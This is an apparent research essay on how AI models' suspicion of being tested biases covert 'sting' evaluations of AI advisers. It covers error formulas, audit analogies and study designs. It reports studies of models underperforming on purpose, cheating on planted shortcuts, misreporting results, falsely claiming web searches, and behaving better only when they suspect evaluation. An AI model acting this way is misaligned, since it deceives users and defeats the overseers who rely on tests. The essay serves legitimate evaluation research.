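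More metagaming didn't come with better conduct. In the scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming had almost vanished by the time OpenAI released o3, and the rate of misconduct had dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario where the model learns that a high score will block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misconduct, which here meant underperforming on purpose, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the survey scenario, the model reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. OpenAI changed many other things about the model along the way, so these figures can't show that metagaming caused the misconduct, but they do make it hard to argue that a model behaves better when it thinks about its grader.

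Incentives also affect how much a model reasons about evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule in the release scenario so that a low score would block release. Reasoning about evaluation had grown during training under the original rule, but it did not grow under the reversed one. An adviser has nothing comparable at stake in Marta's refund. If it considers a grader at all, it will more likely consider what a good answer looks like, which would be a specific address if the grader scores helpfulness or a warning if the grader scores safety.

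### Telling a model that it is in a test

Hsu and Arnesen studied suspicion that arose on its own, so its effect was mixed with the effects of every other difference between the test and real use. An experimenter can avoid this by running the same task twice and changing only what the model is told.

peralice's quick trial did this with a task that contained a planted shortcut. The added sentence, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The older model hardly reacted to the same announcement, so a finding about how one version of an adviser responds to a test may be out of date at the next release.

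However, the sentence told the model both that there was a test and that the test was about behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's result gives reason to suspect that the second part caused much of the effect. Telling the model that it was taking a speed benchmark would help to separate the two.

The sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave. Plain instructions can have an effect of about the same size. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts, and cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule against it to 8.5% with the strictest one. Four models cheated more when told not to, but that finding is shaky because the 1,518 transcripts include only 23 runs per model and prompt, so a single run moves a model's rate by more than 4 points. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran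 the exercises, which is more relevant to a sting. An adviser that reacted this way might stop naming doubtful websites and offer a doubtful phone number instead, which a sting that scores only web addresses would record as an improvement.

Fable 5.2's good conduct also seems narrow. It cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's wider collection of planted shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it a programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, it exploited them. Some of its solutions to other tasks also used different numbers from the ones it had reported. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at leaving recognisable bait alone. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

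If that impression is right, it is a problem for covert tests that use tracked pages, because the refund page is bait. An adviser like Fable 5.2 might take great care over the one address the researchers count while still giving everyone else the same wrong addresses.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic has tried the opposite, making a model less suspicious to see whether it behaves worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often when Anthropic suppressed its features for fake or suspicious content, but that alone does not show that its behaviour changed.

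In a later Claude model, Anthropic inhibited a more specific target, an internal direction it calls "Testing vs. Conversation". The system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that this moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Inhibiting random directions had much smaller effects, so the increase did not come merely from disturbing the model. With its suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

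Suspicion improved conduct in Anthropic's experiment on the later model, but the suspicious models did worse in OpenAI's comparison. These results can both be right. A staged chance to blackmail somebody leaves little doubt about which behaviour would fail the test, so a model that recognises the test can pass by not blackmailing anyone. A warning in the middle of a programming job is easier to misread. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the results, because the companies also used different models and methods.

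A suppression experiment on an adviser would be harder to interpret, because the adviser may need the features for "fake or suspicious content" to recognise a fraudulent shop. If Anthropic suppressed them and the adviser then sent Marta to a scam, it might have done so because it no longer suspected a test or because it no longer suspected the shop. Suppressing the "Testing vs. Conversation" direction seems less likely to cause this problem.

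Outsiders know even less about the size of the effect in the newest Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. An invariant adviser would belong in the last row of the table above, and its suspicion would not harm a sting. Mythos 5.2 doesn't belong there because, by Anthropic's own scoring, its awareness of a test often shaped what it did. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no idea of the direction or size of those changes. Anthropic concedes that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

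### Recognising a trap and taking it anyway

Suspicion does not always change the answer. The largest body of evidence for this comes from computer security, where defenders plant fake passwords and servers to expose intruders. In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai tested whether AI attackers fall for such traps (summarised in the company's *Hacking the Hackers*, 2026). They showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web traffic, to 21 models and asked which lines looked worth attacking. Some lines were harmless, some were real weaknesses and some were traps.

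The models attacked the traps in 78.5% of encounters, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced it in 10% and attacked 68%.

The white paper concludes that whether a model recognises a trap is essentially unrelated to whether it resists it, citing a correlation of 0.08. A correlation of that size across 21 data points would give the reported *p*-value of 0.73, so the comparison appears to be between whole models. It shows that models that voice more suspicion don't attack fewer traps, but not whether a given model is more careful when it is suspicious.

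Some of the examples also support the headline claim only weakly. Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which was a trap it hadn't noticed. Opus 4.8 attacked a trap after writing that nothing in the snapshot looked like deliberate bait. Opus 4.7 is a better example because it wrote that an absurdly old software version might be a honeypot and probed it anyway. If the 73.4% includes many cases like Kimi's, it overstates how often models knowingly attack traps.

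Attacking also carried little risk in this set-up. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered once, with no tools and no memory. A model lost nothing by marking a line in a questionnaire, whereas a human intruder who touches a honeypot may get caught. hrbrmstr also points to a conflicting experiment by the security company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. The Horizon3.ai team does not know whether the environment, the prompts or the kinds of trap explain the difference. The two experiments also measured different things. An attacker that has heard about decoys may become wary of real targets too, which would reduce its success even if it recognised no more traps.

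*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to real conduct, because its agents attacked working web applications that contained planted fake secrets. ARTEX, an attack system running on a DeepSeek model, reported a planted value as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 10 runs it called some item a decoy in its report, but in 5 of those it still presented a planted value as real. In one case, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password and called it a decoy when the login failed, then reported the secret key from the same file as genuine.

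Claude Opus 4.8, the other attacker in the study, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, although it had attacked 73% of the traps in the questionnaire. These figures don't contradict each other, because probing a suspicious line is different from vouching for what it returned, and because the study captured the two attackers' reports in different ways. But they suggest that a model may be careless about touching bait and still careful about what it finally tells its user, which is what matters for an adviser.

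ARTEX's doubts mostly came from checking for consistency. For instance, it found that one endpoint returned the same secret for every request, even for a connection that should have failed. A chatbot that fetches the refund page only once cannot detect such inconsistencies.

A model may also recognise that an action is cheating and still take it when no trap has been set. The UK AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that reasoning about whether an action was cheating did not stop a model from taking it (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). A Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein came across another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and opened the file in its next action (Infobae, *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según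 estudio*, 2026).

These models knew that they were breaking a rule, or that an item might be a trap, which is different from knowing that the whole situation is a test. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, addresses that belief. The study gave models goals that conflicted with their task, and planted chances in four real codebases to pursue those goals secretly. Models that recognised the evaluation typically schemed less, but some still used the planted chances.

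### From coding agents to a member of the public

Almost all of these experiments gave a model an incentive to take a forbidden action and tested whether it would. The model could usually tell that the action was forbidden. Confident false guidance is more often a mistake than a deliberate choice. An adviser that gives the wrong refund address from memory probably cannot tell that it is wrong, and trying to pass a test will not supply the correct one.

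Suspicion can still change such an answer, but only by changing how the adviser handles its own uncertainty. The adviser may run a search it would otherwise have skipped, add a caveat, or decline to name an address. Suspicion can therefore improve the answers of an adviser with a search tool more than those of one that answers from memory, which can do little more than hedge. Results about temptation apply best to the part of a sting where the adviser has reason to doubt the address and must choose whether to admit that doubt.

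A percentage from a hacking exercise can't be applied to a question about airlines, because one model's behaviour can vary widely between kinds of task. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, baits models with ready-made solutions in ten kinds of task. Infobae reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge work such as writing reports.

Conversations between real users and ChatGPT are a better starting point. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million anonymised conversations and had newer models rewrite the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model, when asked whether it was in a test, recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the replayed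 conversations aroused about as much suspicion as real use did.

The replays also gave better forecasts than standard tests. When the frequency of some kind of misbehaviour changed markedly between versions, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. The models were less suspicious in the replays, but the questions also differed, because standard tests consist of deliberately difficult questions that few users ask. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from either difference.

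In one failure that the researchers found through replays, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web. This is close to confident false guidance. Users have reason to trust an answer more if they are told it comes from a web search. Marta's adviser would be telling the same kind of falsehood if it claimed to have looked up the refund address when it had not, and a tester who had only the text of the answer could not detect it. An adviser that suspected a test might actually search, which would make the claim true. It might also claim to have searched more often, if it expected a grader to like answers with sources. The researchers did not test how suspicion affects this behaviour.

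### What to expect in the refund sting

At steps 2 and 3, before the adviser has seen any page connected with the study, it will most likely carry on as usual. Marta's message resembles an ordinary user's, and such messages rarely make a model suspect a test. We can be fairly confident of this for a short, naturally worded question, but less so if the researchers write a long and dramatic story for Marta, which the adviser might take for fiction. None of the experiments above directly tested what happens when a model takes a message for fiction, so the effect on the answer is a guess.

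The direction of the effect is clearest when a search at step 3 turns up the study's published plan. Finding it would make the adviser look safer than it is. The plan explains what counts as a failure, so the adviser is unlikely to misjudge the test's purpose the way some of Hsu and Arnesen's models did. How strongly the adviser would react is much less certain. A plain announcement of a test cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut by about four fifths, but Fable 5.1's by only 7%.

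An odd page at step 4 is the hardest case. The adviser may take the page for a scam and warn Marta, which is good advice whether or not it suspects a test. It may notice that something is wrong and recommend the address anyway, as ARTEX did with its planted keys. Or it may treat the page as an injection attack and ignore the notice that would have corrected its mistake. The wording of the notice could matter. A statement to human readers that the site doesn't belong to the airline is ordinary information, but an instruction to AI systems about what to say about the site looks like an injection, which a well-trained adviser has good reason to ignore.

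Exam-style guessing has the weakest support. Kalai and colleagues give a reason why models guess, but no evidence that they guess more when they suspect a test. Suspicion could also reduce guessing, because an adviser that thinks it is in a safety test may expect a penalty for wrong addresses and so not name any.

A ranking of several advisers can survive these distortions even when the gaps between their scores become meaningless. OpenAI's results offer some support for trusting the order, since the models that respected warnings more often in its test also tended to do so in real use. But in the Fable comparison, adding the sentence about a benchmark widened the gap between the two versions from 23 points to 46, because only one of them reacted to it.

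## Calculating the error and designing a sting that limits it

The error that suspicion puts into a sting depends on how often the adviser suspects a test and on how much its answers change when it does. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the adviser suspects a test. Let *p*₀ be its rate of confident false guidance when it suspects nothing, and *p*₁ its rate when it does. The sting measures a mixture of the two:

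measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *p*₀ + *a* × *p*₁

If real users never arouse suspicion, they get *p*₀. Subtracting *p*₀ from the measured rate leaves the error:

error = *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The error is negative if suspicion makes the adviser more careful, and positive if it makes the adviser guess or play along. It is zero if the adviser suspects every tester but answers as usual.

Models sometimes suspect that real conversations are tests too. If the adviser does so in a share *b* of real conversations, the error becomes (*a* − *b*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). For a question like Marta's, *b* is probably close to zero, so the invented examples below leave it out.

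Suppose an adviser misleads 20% of real users, but its rate falls to 5% when it suspects a test, which happens in half of the sting's conversations. The sting measures 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. A second adviser never suspects a test and misleads 15% of users. The first adviser looks safer, although it misleads a third more real users. Running more conversations would reduce the random error from about 2 points either way with 1,000 conversations to less than 1 with 10,000, but the result would still be 7.5 points too low.

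Researchers often won't know *p*₁. Suppose the sting measures a false-guidance rate of 12%, and the researchers think the adviser suspected a test in 20% of conversations but can't tell which ones. If suspicion removes all false guidance, the whole 12% came from the other 80% of conversations, and *p*₀ is 12 ÷ 80 = 15%. At the other extreme, the adviser gave false guidance only when it was suspicious, so *p*₁ is 60% and *p*₀ is 0. The true rate, *p*₀, could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 15%. If the researchers are confident that suspicion never makes this adviser give more false guidance, the range narrows to 12% to 15%.

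Even the upper limit of 15% assumes that without suspicion, the adviser would have given false answers at the same rate in the suspicious conversations as in the rest. But it might get suspicious of exactly the questions it answers worst. If all 120 false answers came from the 800 unsuspicious conversations, and the adviser would have answered falsely in all 200 others had it suspected nothing, the true rate would be 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. This case is extreme, but the researchers can't rule it out with the sting's own data.

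Uptake can have a larger error than the rate of false guidance, because it is that rate multiplied by the share of users who act on the advice. Suppose the adviser gives confident false guidance in 20% of conversations and 30% of the volunteers who receive it open the address, so uptake is 6%. When the adviser suspects a test, it adds a warning to half of its false answers. Those no longer count, so the rate of false guidance falls to 10%. The other false answers sound less certain, so only 15% of the volunteers who receive them open the address, and uptake falls to 1.5%. If the adviser is suspicious in half of the conversations, measured uptake is 3.75% instead of 6%, which is more than a third too low. The measured rate of false guidance is 15% instead of 20%, which is a quarter too low.

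The adviser's own visits to the page bias the count in the opposite direction. The two errors may partly cancel, so a plausible uptake figure is no evidence that either is small.

### Why deleting suspicious conversations doesn't work

An obvious remedy is to delete every conversation in which the adviser mentions a test. Researchers who audit people do something similar. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, actors posing as customers visited pharmacists, who had agreed to telephone the researchers whenever they suspected a customer was an actor, so the researchers could exclude those visits.

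This removes only the conversations in which the adviser voices its suspicion. The first adviser was suspicious in 500 of its 1,000 conversations. If it voiced that suspicion in 200 of them, deleting those would leave 500 unsuspicious conversations with a 20% rate of false answers and 300 suspicious ones with a 5% rate, or 115 false answers in 800 conversations. The estimate would rise from 12.5% to 14.4%, still far below the true 20%.

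Models often seem to suspect a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness that the model acts on but doesn't state. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers built a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that reveals its awareness by printing a visible marker. The marker appeared on 45.6% of the prompts where the original model had voiced some awareness, and on 17.2% of those where it had voiced none. The marker is an imperfect measure, however, because it appeared less often on prompts where the original model had voiced a narrower kind of awareness, about the intent to evaluate, than on other prompts.

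Deleting conversations in which the adviser states suspicion can also make the estimate worse, because they may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose half of Marta's messages are short and half tell a long, dramatic story. Without suspicion, the adviser would give false guidance to 10% of the short messages and 30% of the long ones, so the true rate is 20%. But it suspects that every long message is a test, says so each time, and becomes more careful, which halves its rate on them to 15%. The sting measures 12.5%. If the researchers delete the conversations with stated suspicion, only the short messages remain and the estimate drops to 10%.

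There is some evidence that suspicion depends on the message in this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can tell test prompts from real ones before the model writes any reasoning. The paper infers that whether the model will mention a test depends mainly on the prompt rather than on the course of its reasoning.

The same paper finds mixed evidence on whether stating a suspicion changes what a model does. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open reasoning models, even when they inserted or removed the statement. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating a suspicion increased refusals by Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Researchers running a sting should therefore publish the result both with and without the suspicious conversations, report how many there were, and treat neither result as corrected for the effect of suspicion.

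### How audits of people handle detection

In one economics experiment, detection probably hid more than half of the effect being measured. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which tested whether US mortgage lenders discriminate against same-gender couples. The researchers sent 118 loan officers four emails each, a week apart and in random order, two from invented same-gender couples and two from invented different-gender couples.

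Across all the emails, same-gender couples were 11.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply. The researchers suspected that some officers had found it odd to hear from two such couples in one month. When they kept only the first two weeks and dropped everything from the second same-gender email onwards, the gap was 27.2 points. In the first week, officers answered 42.9% of same-gender couples and 70.8% of the others. By the fourth week, they still answered 42.9% of same-gender couples but only 26.2% of the others, so the apparent discrimination had reversed.

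Detection is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because nobody asked the officers whether they had noticed anything, and the restricted sample is small. If an AI adviser's product remembers past chats, an account that asks about refunds four times may reveal the test, just as a fourth email may reveal it to a loan officer. Researchers running a sting can use each account only once, or apply the same check by comparing first conversations with later ones. A shift in the rate of false guidance between them is a warning sign that the adviser may have detected the test.

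Medical researchers who send actors to doctors as unannounced patients often ask the doctors afterwards whether they suspected anyone. Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, report that trainee doctors detected 45 of 104 visits by actors posing as problem drinkers, and scored substantially higher on those visits. The difference remained when the researchers compared detected and undetected visits to the same trainee, so it can't be due only to better doctors being better at spotting actors. Trainees most often recognised the actors by who they were and how they behaved. Some did not act like drinkers, and some belonged to a different social class from the clinic's usual patients.

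Doctors also raise false alarms. In recent studies from low- and middle-income countries, doctors and other health workers detected at most 5% of the actors and reported 1% to 6% of real patients as actors, according to Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*. A 5% detection rate could therefore consist largely of lucky guesses, which is why the error formula includes *b*.

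A reported detection rate of zero can be just as hard to interpret. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online doctors in China, counted detection as 0 because no doctor voiced any suspicion. Likewise, an AI adviser's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it didn't detect one.

### Comparing the designs

Researchers can prevent exposure, or they can let it happen and measure its effect. The designs in this table do one or the other.

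| Design | What it protects or measures | What it costs | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human sees the endpoint | The counting address never enters the conversation | No follow-up question about the address; volunteers know they are in a study | Apparently not in a published sting |
| A fresh domain for each conversation | A stored copy from one conversation cannot reach the next | Money and work; a new domain may itself look odd | In part: Seiden and colleagues used 20 domains, and Chen and colleagues used a new tag for each address |
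| Registering a name only after the adviser gives it | The adviser's first answers cannot depend on the page | Works only for wrong names that the adviser repeats | Yes, with software packages |
| Browsing switched off in one arm | Search results and live fetches cannot enter the answers in that arm | That arm tests a different product from the one most people use | Yes, with benchmarks |
| A matched arm told that it is a test | Estimates how the adviser answers when it suspects a test | More conversations; an announcement is stronger than a suspicion | Yes, in laboratory tests |
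| A search for the study before launch | Finds leaks while researchers can still fix them | Little, but a new leak can appear the next day | A proposal |

A fresh domain for each conversation suits a sting in which the researchers choose the address, but in the refund sting the adviser chooses it. The endpoint is useful only if the adviser repeats the same wrong name. At $10 per domain, fresh domains for 2,000 conversations would also cost about $20,000.

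Switching browsing off changes two things at once, because the adviser loses both its chance of finding the endpoint and its ability to check facts. Researchers can separate these effects by running both arms before and after the page goes up. Here is an invented case:

| | Before the page goes up | After |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing on | 12% | 7% |
| Browsing off | 22% | 20% |

A new page can't reach an adviser that has no browsing, so the fall from 22% to 20% in that arm must have another cause, such as an update to the model. If that cause had the same effect in both arms, it explains 2 of the 5 points by which the browsing arm fell, and the page explains the other 3. Comparing the arms also solves a problem with registering names afterwards, when the provider may change its product between the two measurements. However, the researchers need a consumer app that lets them switch browsing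 off.

The told arm has the best evidence behind it. *Value Leakage* examines whether models' own values bias their answers. In its Donation Bet task, adding a note that the task was an evaluation increased stated awareness of the test and greatly reduced the bias in almost all models. The paper argues that hidden awareness is therefore unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already knew it was being tested would not have reacted to the note. This is a good argument against full awareness in every run, but a weaker one against partial awareness. The note might also work as an instruction to behave well, even on a model that already suspects a test.

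A told arm estimates *p*₁ but not *a*, so the researchers still need an estimate of how often the adviser becomes suspicious in ordinary conversations. If the measured rate is 12.5% in the ordinary arm and 5% in the told arm, the formula gives a true rate of 20% if the adviser was suspicious in half of the ordinary conversations, but 13.3% if it was suspicious in a tenth of them. When the two arms give the same rate, the researchers can't tell whether the adviser behaves the same when it suspects a test or had already suspected one in every ordinary conversation.

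The wording of the announcement also matters, because a model's answer can depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that on FORTRESS, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. A sting could therefore use two told arms, one announcing a test of helpfulness and the other a test of safety. If the two announcements move the rate in opposite directions, the researchers can't assume that suspicion makes their estimate too low.

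Both arms must use the same version of the adviser. Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011), in *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, compared 111 practising doctors who received unannounced actors with 59 medical students who knew they were seeing actors. The doctors' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. The researchers attribute the gap to the announcement, assuming that practising doctors are at least as competent and motivated as students.

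A told arm, in which the adviser is told it is being tested, needs few conversations when suspicion has a large effect. By a standard calculation, about 75 conversations in each arm give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% with the same probability would take about 6,000 in each, but a reaction that small can't add more than 2 percentage points of error to the result.

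The check before launch needs care, because an adviser that fetches the page may keep a copy. The researchers should first use an ordinary search engine to look for the address, the persona's wording, and the team's names together with the topic. Then, before the page goes up, they can ask the adviser Marta's question from an account they won't use in the study. If this makes the adviser try the address, its tools may cache the failure for hours, so the researchers should wait at least a day before they begin.

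For the refund sting, it would be sensible to measure false guidance before registering anything, then count uptake through links that only volunteers see. A small arm in which the adviser is told it is being tested would show whether suspicion changes this adviser's behaviour much. Marta's follow-up at step 4, where she pastes the address, exposes the adviser most directly, so it should be run and reported separately.

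### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has replayed real conversations with a newer model rewriting a reply, which requires no persona or endpoint. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, uses 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour in the replays with those in real use.

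They measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classed the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considered grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

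The calculated error depends on how researchers measure awareness. Suppose an adviser has a true rate of 20%, suspicion removes all of its false guidance, and a sting is as recognisable as the tests in the last column. If researchers used the highest rate of stated awareness as *a*, they would calculate an error of 5.4 points. If they used the share that the model classed as tests when asked, the error would be about 19 points. The lower figure leaves out awareness that the adviser doesn't state, while the higher one includes tests that it might recognise only when asked. If the sting aroused no more suspicion than ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the error would be zero on either measure.

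The forecasts were imprecise even though awareness was low. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. For fabricated facts, meaning claims that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue, the forecast was 127 and the real figure was 322. For concealed uncertainty, the category most similar to confident false guidance, the forecast was 339 and the real figure was 247.

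Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the first invented example above, the sting was wrong by a factor of 1.6 (20% against 12.5%), so replaying conversations isn't necessarily more accurate than a sting that the adviser sometimes recognises.

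Replays also can't measure uptake, because no user receives the new reply. And if the model needs a tool, somebody has to recreate what the tool would have returned. OpenAI's team did this for its own employees' programming sessions by letting a second model consult the original conversation, the project's code and records of past tool use. Another model, asked to tell a real session from a replayed one, mistook the replay for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked these aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

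Outside researchers can't repeat the study, because developers usually can't share the private conversations it used. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Replaying about 100,000 of these conversations predicted OpenAI's real rates to within a factor of roughly three on average. For six categories related to tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

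Most outsiders also can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, the largest increase of any category. The missing reasoning matters less when a test has a known correct answer. Anyone can check whether an address belongs to the airline without reading the adviser's reasoning, so the refund sting has an advantage over replays for outside researchers.

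### Publishing the endpoint or keeping it secret

Other researchers can repeat a sting exactly only if they know its questions, addresses and scoring rules. Once these are public, a repeat may measure what a later adviser has read about the study. Audits of people have less of this problem. Button, Harrell and colleagues (2026) put the pre-analysis plan for their study of discrimination by mental health providers in a public registry, under a title that identifies the study as an audit. But a therapist who gets an email from a new client is unlikely to search a registry of economics experiments.

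Leaving the addresses out of the publication may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on synthetic documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks without stating that they were being tested. If real papers have the same effect, a detailed account of the refund sting could change later advisers' answers even if it doesn't name the airline.

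Keeping the refund address secret stops a model from remembering it, but doesn't make a scripted message look more natural. Two of OpenAI's traditional tests were private, and GPT-5.2 still classed 98.9% and 99.5% of their runs as tests when asked, mostly because of obvious features such as exam-style questions.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by publishing the procedure instead of the endpoint. Another team could then ask a newer adviser the same kind of question, collect its own wrong addresses and register one of them. This would test whether the finding holds in general, but not whether the original team made a mistake. To let reviewers check for mistakes, the original team could show them the transcripts and addresses if they agree not to put them online.

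The team can also keep its plan secret during the study and still prove afterward that it did not change the plan midway. Before the study begins, it publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the plan's text. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long plan from its hash, but once the team releases the plan, anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

Researchers could measure the effect of publication by publishing only some of the wrong addresses. Suppose a team has 40, publishes 20 chosen at random, and keeps the rest secret. A year later, a new model gives confident false guidance on 6% of questions about the published addresses and 14% of questions about the secret ones. Apart from chance differences between the two sets, publication explains the 8-percentage-point gap. Nobody seems to have tried this with a sting.

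The secret half would cost money to maintain, and readers would have to trust the team about addresses they could not see. The team would also have to renew every domain, published or secret, for as long as AI advisers recommend it. If a registration lapsed, a criminal could buy an address where advisers were already sending people who wanted a refund.
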